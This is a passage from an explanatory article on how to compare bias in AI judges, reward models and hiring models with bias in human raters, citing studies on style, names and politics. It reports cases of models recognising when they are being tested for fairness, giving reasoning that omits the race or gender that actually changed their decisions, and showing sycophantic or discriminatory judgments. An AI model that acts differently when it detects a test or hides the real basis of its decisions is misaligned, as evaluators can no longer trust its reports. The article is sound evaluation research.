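Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences by adding new training examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to this altered one. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

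Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance, including increases of about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy. The new examples add a feature only to losing answers, so they train a model to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight. Training it to give the feature no weight would also require examples in which the better answer has the feature.

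The repair also shows how much a judgment of bias depends on the standard. When the researchers trained the models on examples for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, much closer to people's 20.9% but much further from 50%. The repair made the models less biased if people were right to dislike the jargon, but if the jargon was irrelevant, it gave them a bias they had hardly had before.

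### The same text with a different label

An evaluator can avoid errors from rewriting a text by changing only what the judge learns about it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles. They paired each passage with GPT-4's attempt at the same style and asked 556 people and 13 language models which matched the style better. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and others saw the names swapped.

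| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Effect of swapping | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The passages were identical in all three conditions, so subtracting the second row from the third cancels any difference in quality between Queneau's writing and GPT-4's. People and models both favoured passages labelled as human-written, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for models. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' preference, because they showed a similar one when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

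Careless answers make people's measured bias smaller. But carelessness alone could explain the difference between the models' 34.3 points and the people's 13.7 only if the people had answered at random about 60% of the time. The difference is therefore good evidence that the models were more biased than the people on this task.

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human culture, partly through the preference data used to train them. They didn't test this, and their participants were not the people who supplied that data.

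*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites two other comparisons of people with AI judges. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues found weaknesses including deference to claimed authority and a preference for attractive formatting. Lee and colleagues found that AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty, while people did not.

### How small a difference counts as none?

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven AI judges on answers to 4,500 questions, changing the answers' tone or length, or adding citations or comments about the answer. Adding a note that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. Adding a note that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the score, to 5.38. Evaluators should therefore test both directions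 rather than assume that the effects are equal and opposite.

The researchers also had to show that their changes didn't make the answers worse. Computer science graduate students compared altered answers with the originals on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equivalent. They judged 250 pairs for each of six kinds of change. All the average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.04.

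None of the averages for the changes to length and tone differed significantly from 3. Xu and colleagues point out that a test with too few pairs will often miss a real difference, so this result isn't evidence that the answers were equivalent. They therefore used an equivalence test.

1. Before the test, choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. Xu and colleagues chose 0.30 points.
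2. Test whether the average is significantly above the lower limit, here 2.70.
3. Test whether it is significantly below the upper limit, here 3.30.
4. Call the two versions equivalent only if both tests succeed.

The versions pass the equivalence test at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval fits between the two limits. For the change in length, the average rating of overall quality was 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.55. With 250 pairs, the interval runs from 2.88 to 3.00, so the versions pass. With only ten pairs and the same average, it would run from about 2.62 to 3.26. The difference from 3 would still not be significant, but the versions would fail the equivalence test.

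The students' ratings passed this test for all six kinds of change. Xu and colleagues conclude that lower quality can't explain the AI judges' lower scores. This is reasonable evidence that the AI judges overreacted, but it doesn't measure how much more biased they were than people. The students saw both versions together, so they could easily see that only a note had changed, while the AI judges scored each answer separately. A fair comparison would require people and models to do the same task.

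It would also use the same margin for both. A margin of 0.30 is 7.5% of the range from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to about 0.68 points on the AI judges' range from 1 to 10. The average drop across all the negative changes was 0.36 points for GPT-4.1, 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B. By this rough conversion, these drops would also be too small to count, although individual kinds of change may have had larger effects.

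Equivalence tests need many pairs. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model chooses each version between 45% and 55% of the time. With 100 pairs, the 90% interval extends about 8 percentage points in each direction, so the model would fail even if it chose each version exactly half the time. An unbiased model would need about 860 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing.

A model can be less biased than its raters without being free of bias, as long as its lean is smaller than theirs. If the raters lean 12 points towards length, the model must lean less than 12 points in either direction, after allowing for uncertainty in both figures.

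### When the edit changes something else

An edit meant to alter only style can change which of two answers is better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test from pairs of answers with known human preferences. They added irrelevant features, then used a strong language model to remove cases where the edit seemed to reverse the true preference. To separate bias from ordinary mistakes, they counted only cases the judge got right before the edit.

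These precautions depend on other judgments. The language model that checks the edits may share a bias with the judges it helps to test, and the original preferences came from people. Counting only the cases a judge got right the first time also doesn't remove noise. A judge who makes random errors on 10% of choices will get about 10% of those cases wrong on a second attempt, even if the edit has no effect. Evaluators therefore need to repeat some unaltered pairs as a control.

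Tapwal and colleagues describe two further controls. One gives the judge two identical texts, so the correct answer must be a tie. The other adds a credible-looking label that contains no information, which shows whether the judge reacts to labels in general.

Typing mistakes can also distort the measurement. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues asked four language models to detect social bias in 3,822 short texts. For example, a text might discuss which of two named employees lacked stamina. The models had to say whether it pointed to one of them or to neither, and the researchers counted a choice of either person as a finding of bias.

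The researchers then put typos into about 30% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict from "neither" to a named person 240 times, and from a named person to "neither" only twice. The much newer GPT-5.4 made 30 changes of the first kind and 24 of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The rules for adding typos were meant to preserve the meaning, but the researchers didn't have people check the altered texts.

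These results concern bias that a model finds in someone else's text, not a preference in its own judgments. They matter when an evaluator uses a language model to look for bias in written explanations from raters and from the model under test. People make more typing mistakes, so a judge that is sensitive to typos could find more bias in their explanations even if the content were the same. Correcting the spelling in both sets first would reduce this problem. Double rewriting tends to correct spelling too, but its results may not hold for the messier text that people write.

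### Biases that nobody thought to test

A matched-pair test covers only the features that someone chose to vary. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tested a method of reducing bias on five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and says it is unclear whether the method works for others. Researchers also keep finding new biases. Fein and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models and found familiar biases as well as new ones related to the order of answers and the writing styles of particular models.

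Researchers have started to automate the search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then alters the answers to check whether the suggested feature affects the score. But it treats a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with people about it, so it would overlook any bias that the reward model shares with people.

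A test also misses any bias that affects both versions equally. In the dialect example, the imitator flags a disputed comment regardless of its length or whether it has an exclamation mark, so it would pass tests of length and punctuation. Revealing its bias would require pairs that differ in dialect, and it is harder to be sure that two such versions deserve the same label.

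## Do matched pairs work for race, gender and politics?

Economists used matched pairs to study employers long before anyone tried them on language models. They sent out fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a race or gender, and counted the callbacks (replies inviting the applicant to go further). They treated any difference in callback rates between the groups as bias.

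### How employers react to names

In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a callback rate of about 6.5% for Black names and 3.2 percentage points more for White names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that better résumés helped applicants with White names substantially but made little difference for those with Black names.

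Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 2.1 points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 points for applications to the same employer for the same type of job.

These employers did not know they were being tested, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates to interview from résumés of similar quality, whose names and student groups indicated race. Without AI recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

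The human standard is therefore a gap of about 2 points if we use employers and about zero if we use these participants. A model with a gap of 1 point would be less biased than the employers but more biased than the participants. Paid raters who label data for an AI company may resemble the participants more, since they also know that someone will study their answers.

### The same test for language models

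Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models the task that Kline, Rose and Walters had given employers. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of applicants to real job postings, one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant back. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Callback rate for Black names minus rate for White names | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Employers (same employer and type of job) | −1.6 points | 1.6 |
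| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | −2.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | +0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | +3.01 | 3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | +0.14 (could be chance) | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Later models favoured Black names or showed no clear preference. Eleven of the 14 models were closer to zero than the employers were.

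These prompts contained little besides the posting and the applicant's details. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such tests can miss a large bias. They told models not to discriminate, and the models hardly discriminated in simple prompts. But when they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. With these details added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed preferences of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just "yes" or "no".

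The effect was hard to predict. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed it, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. That second test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet. The largest differences were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

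The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned them. An evaluator who reads a model's reasons instead of comparing its decisions would miss the bias.

Which gender a model favours can also depend on what the evaluator asks for. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for callbacks. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The average estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, but the male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave the male version a higher estimate, but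 only one of four acting as a senior expert did.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than half a point. This is good evidence that, with minimal prompts, these models react less to names than employers do. It doesn't show how the models would behave with the company details that Karvonen and Marks added.

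### Size and direction

Suppose raters call back applicants from group B 2 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants from group A, and a model calls them back 3 percentage points more often. The model has removed the raters' prejudice against group B, but it is more biased than they are because its effect of +3 is further from zero than their −2. An evaluator who reported only the signed effects could mistake this reversal for an improvement, while reporting only their sizes would hide that the model disadvantages group A instead of group B.

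Averaging the two doesn't remove either bias. If the raters and the model each evaluate half of the applications, the overall effect is +0.5, which looks almost fair. But bias still affects every evaluation, and whether it helps or hurts an applicant depends on whether the application goes to the raters or the model.

Statistical uncertainty also affects the two comparisons differently. Suppose each effect has a standard error of 1 point. The signed effects differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the model and the raters clearly treat group B differently. Their distances from zero differ by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The evaluator would know that the model had reversed the bias, but not whether it had made the bias larger.

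A small average effect can also hide many differences within pairs. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but many of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 6% of pairs. The effect of a name on Llama's answers may have depended on the job or on the particular name.

Comparing percentage points can mislead when one judge accepts many more people than the other. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback rate was 9.7% for White names and 6.5% for Black names, so the odds of a callback were about 1.55 times as high for White names. If a model with the same odds ratio accepted 56% of applicants with Black names, roughly the shortlisting rate in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, it would accept 66% of those with White names. The gap would be 10 points instead of 3. A fair comparison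 therefore needs similar acceptance rates, or a measure that takes them into account, such as the odds ratio.

### What a name stands for

A name can suggest a person's class, age or nationality as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate race from class. One reply is that none of these should affect the decision, so any effect of the name is a bias. That argument supports a claim about names, but it doesn't show that race is the cause.

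Suppose changing a White name to a Black one lowers raters' scores by 2 points, 0.5 because of race and 1.5 because of the social class that the name suggests. A model reacts only to race and lowers its score by 1 point. The model is less biased than the raters about names (1 point against 2) but more biased about race (1 point against 0.5). To separate the effects of race and class, an evaluator could choose Black and White names that people associate with similar incomes and levels of education.

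Adding other clues makes race more obvious but can introduce other differences between the résumés. Karvonen and Marks tested résumés that mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or at a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. They chose universities of similar standing but acknowledge that an employer might see other differences between them. Some of the clubs and activities in Keita and colleagues' résumés could also be relevant to the job.

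A judge may also fail to notice the clue. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models which group each résumé was meant to suggest. The models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. When they failed, they mostly said they couldn't tell. A judge who doesn't notice a clue won't react to it, but may still discriminate when a person's race is obvious.

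A deeper objection is that changing a name doesn't change a person's race. Race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them throughout their lives. Two résumés that differ only in the name leave all of this out. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to define discrimination as the effect of changing race while everything else stays the same. In her view, someone who calls an action discriminatory is both describing it and judging it to be wrong, so deciding whether an action is discriminatory requires an account of what racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of what is fair.

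Researchers often reply that they are changing how an employer perceives the applicant's race, which is possible even if changing race itself is not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. Even if it isn't, the experiment still measures how much a judge's decision changes when the name does. An evaluator can compare that effect in a model and its raters without claiming to have measured all racial discrimination.

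A judge who ignores the names on résumés may still penalise gaps in employment that earlier discrimination caused. Both résumés in a matched pair contain the same gaps, so the test can't detect this. If raters react to names but make allowances for such gaps, and a model does neither, the model will look less biased in the test even if its decisions harm the affected group more overall.

### When judges notice the test

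Raters who see two applications that differ only in the name can easily guess the purpose, and so can models. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what they thought an obvious test was for. The models suggested fairness or bias in 89% of cases when they answered in their own words, and always identified it when given multiple-choice answers.

The models also ranked the applicants as equal every time they differed only in name. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the rankings may have been equal because the applications were equivalent, not because the models were trying to appear fair. Either way, such a test can't show how the models would treat applicants who differ in quality.

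Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They gave models sets of four applications of different quality and varied which race appeared with which application, so that the differences in quality cancelled out over many sets. Models identified this version as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes, models chose fairness for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of similar sets in which all the names came from the same group. The list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

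To check that the disguised test could detect bias, the researchers added artificial differences to some rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 positions, they measured 0.48, but they couldn't reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. Being listed first also raised an application by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any effect of race or gender they measured on the rankings, so always listing one group first could create a false appearance of bias.

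Raters need the same precautions, or they may hide their bias and make the model look worse by comparison. If each rater saw only one version of an application, mixed in with ordinary work, the test would be closer to what employers see.

### Requests from opposing political sides

Political tests change a request's viewpoint instead of a person's name. An evaluator might ask a model to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and then, in similar words, for a Republican one. The two answers can't be identical, so someone has to judge whether the model treated the requests equally.

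*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. It also checked whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help. On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported 98.3% on the same pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, again with a Claude model as the grader.

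OpenAI used a different design in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded each answer separately for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. Zero means no bias, but even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

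Neither company reports giving its raters the same task. Anthropic says that human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time. But graders that share a political bias would also agree. And a grader might miss a slant in a model's answers if both treat the same language as neutral.

The same model can score very differently on another test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models write about 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test, but only 38% on the new measure of whether a model uses similar language and framing for both sides. GPT-5.5 was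 also the judge for the new measure, though the researchers report that other AI judges ranked the models in the same order.

Scores like these measure how unequal the answers are, but not which side the answers favour. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adds a signed measure to Anthropic's method by subtracting the amount of refusal or hedging on one side from the amount on the other. An evaluator needs such a measure to tell whether a model has reduced its raters' political bias or reversed it.

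### Asking people from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human judges and a different reference point in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues and their opinions of AI answers. They count an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

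| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Liberal side | Conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Written from the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |

These figures show how the mix of raters could give a model a political bias. Suppose a developer trained a model to produce the answers with the highest average approval. The balanced answer would score higher than the default one if the raters were evenly split. But if more than about 73% of the raters were on the liberal side, the default answer would score higher, because the liberals' slight preference for it would outweigh the conservatives' stronger objection.

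Balanced approval can also mislead. If one side distrusts AI in general, a model might have to favour that side to get equal approval. The study doesn't show whether the models were less biased than people, because it measured how people judge answers, not how fairly they would answer the questions themselves.

### When the evidence is unequal

Equal treatment is a reasonable target when two people ask for help with persuasive essays on opposing sides, because both want the same service. It is less reasonable when they ask what the evidence shows. Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, but an accurate answer can't provide that if one side has much less evidence.

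Suppose ten good studies examine whether a policy reduces crime, and eight find that it does. The correct difference between studies in favour and against is then 6. Raters prefer a summary that counts two of the favourable studies as unfavourable, so it cites six in favour and four against, a difference of 2. A model's summary cites seven in favour and three against, a difference of 4, which is closer to the correct one. If the target were zero, the raters would seem less biased than the model.

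Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. But many political questions involve both. Support for a carbon tax depends partly on what someone expects it to achieve.

Phan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful moved them to the left, and conclude that developers need to correct the bias afterwards. Some of the movement may instead have come from learning facts that one side disputes. The movement alone doesn't show whether this happened, and removing all of it could make the model less accurate. Phan and colleagues' own method trains a model towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, though they acknowledge that the midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus. If one answer is more extreme, the midpoint shifts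 towards that side.

An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which pairs of requests should be treated equally and which should get different answers because the evidence differs. For the second kind, the evaluator has to use experts or outcomes to determine how the answers should differ, since this can't be determined from the requests alone.

### Testing a model against its own raters

No published study appears to have used matched pairs for race, gender or politics to compare a model with the people who labelled its training data. Researchers have compared models with the employers in field experiments, but those employers did not train the models. AI companies could run the test, since they have access to both their models and the labellers. Anthropic, for example, has crowd workers choose between answers to help improve its models, according to its system card.

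A direct test could work as follows.

1. Recruit the original raters, or new ones from the same pool, and give them the original instructions.
2. Randomly assign each rater one version of each item, hidden among ordinary items, without showing them the model's answers.
3. Give the model the same items in the same format, with the same limit on how many it may accept.
4. Check separately that both the raters and the model notice the feature that differs.
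5. Report the direction and size of both effects, with the uncertainty in the difference between their distances from zero.

For politics, the raters would judge answers rather than write them. The evaluator could show them equally good essays for opposing policies and check whether they score one side lower. A reward model could score the same essays. Someone would first have to establish that the essays were equally good, perhaps by asking people from both sides.

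The evaluator also shouldn't choose items because the model failed on them. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, searched automatically for realistic questions that made models treat people differently. In one example, Grok 4 drafted an email for a co-founder, proposing a 40% share for a man and an equal 33% share for a woman. All the models they tested showed some bias. Such a search is good for finding faults, but the resulting questions would unfairly favour people over the model, because nobody searched for the questions on which people do worst.

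The main demand would be on the raters' time. If raters accept about half of the items, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% probability takes about 9,800 judgments of each version, or nearly 20,000 in total. Scores on a fine scale could reduce this number, because they can reflect a preference too slight to change a yes-or-no answer.
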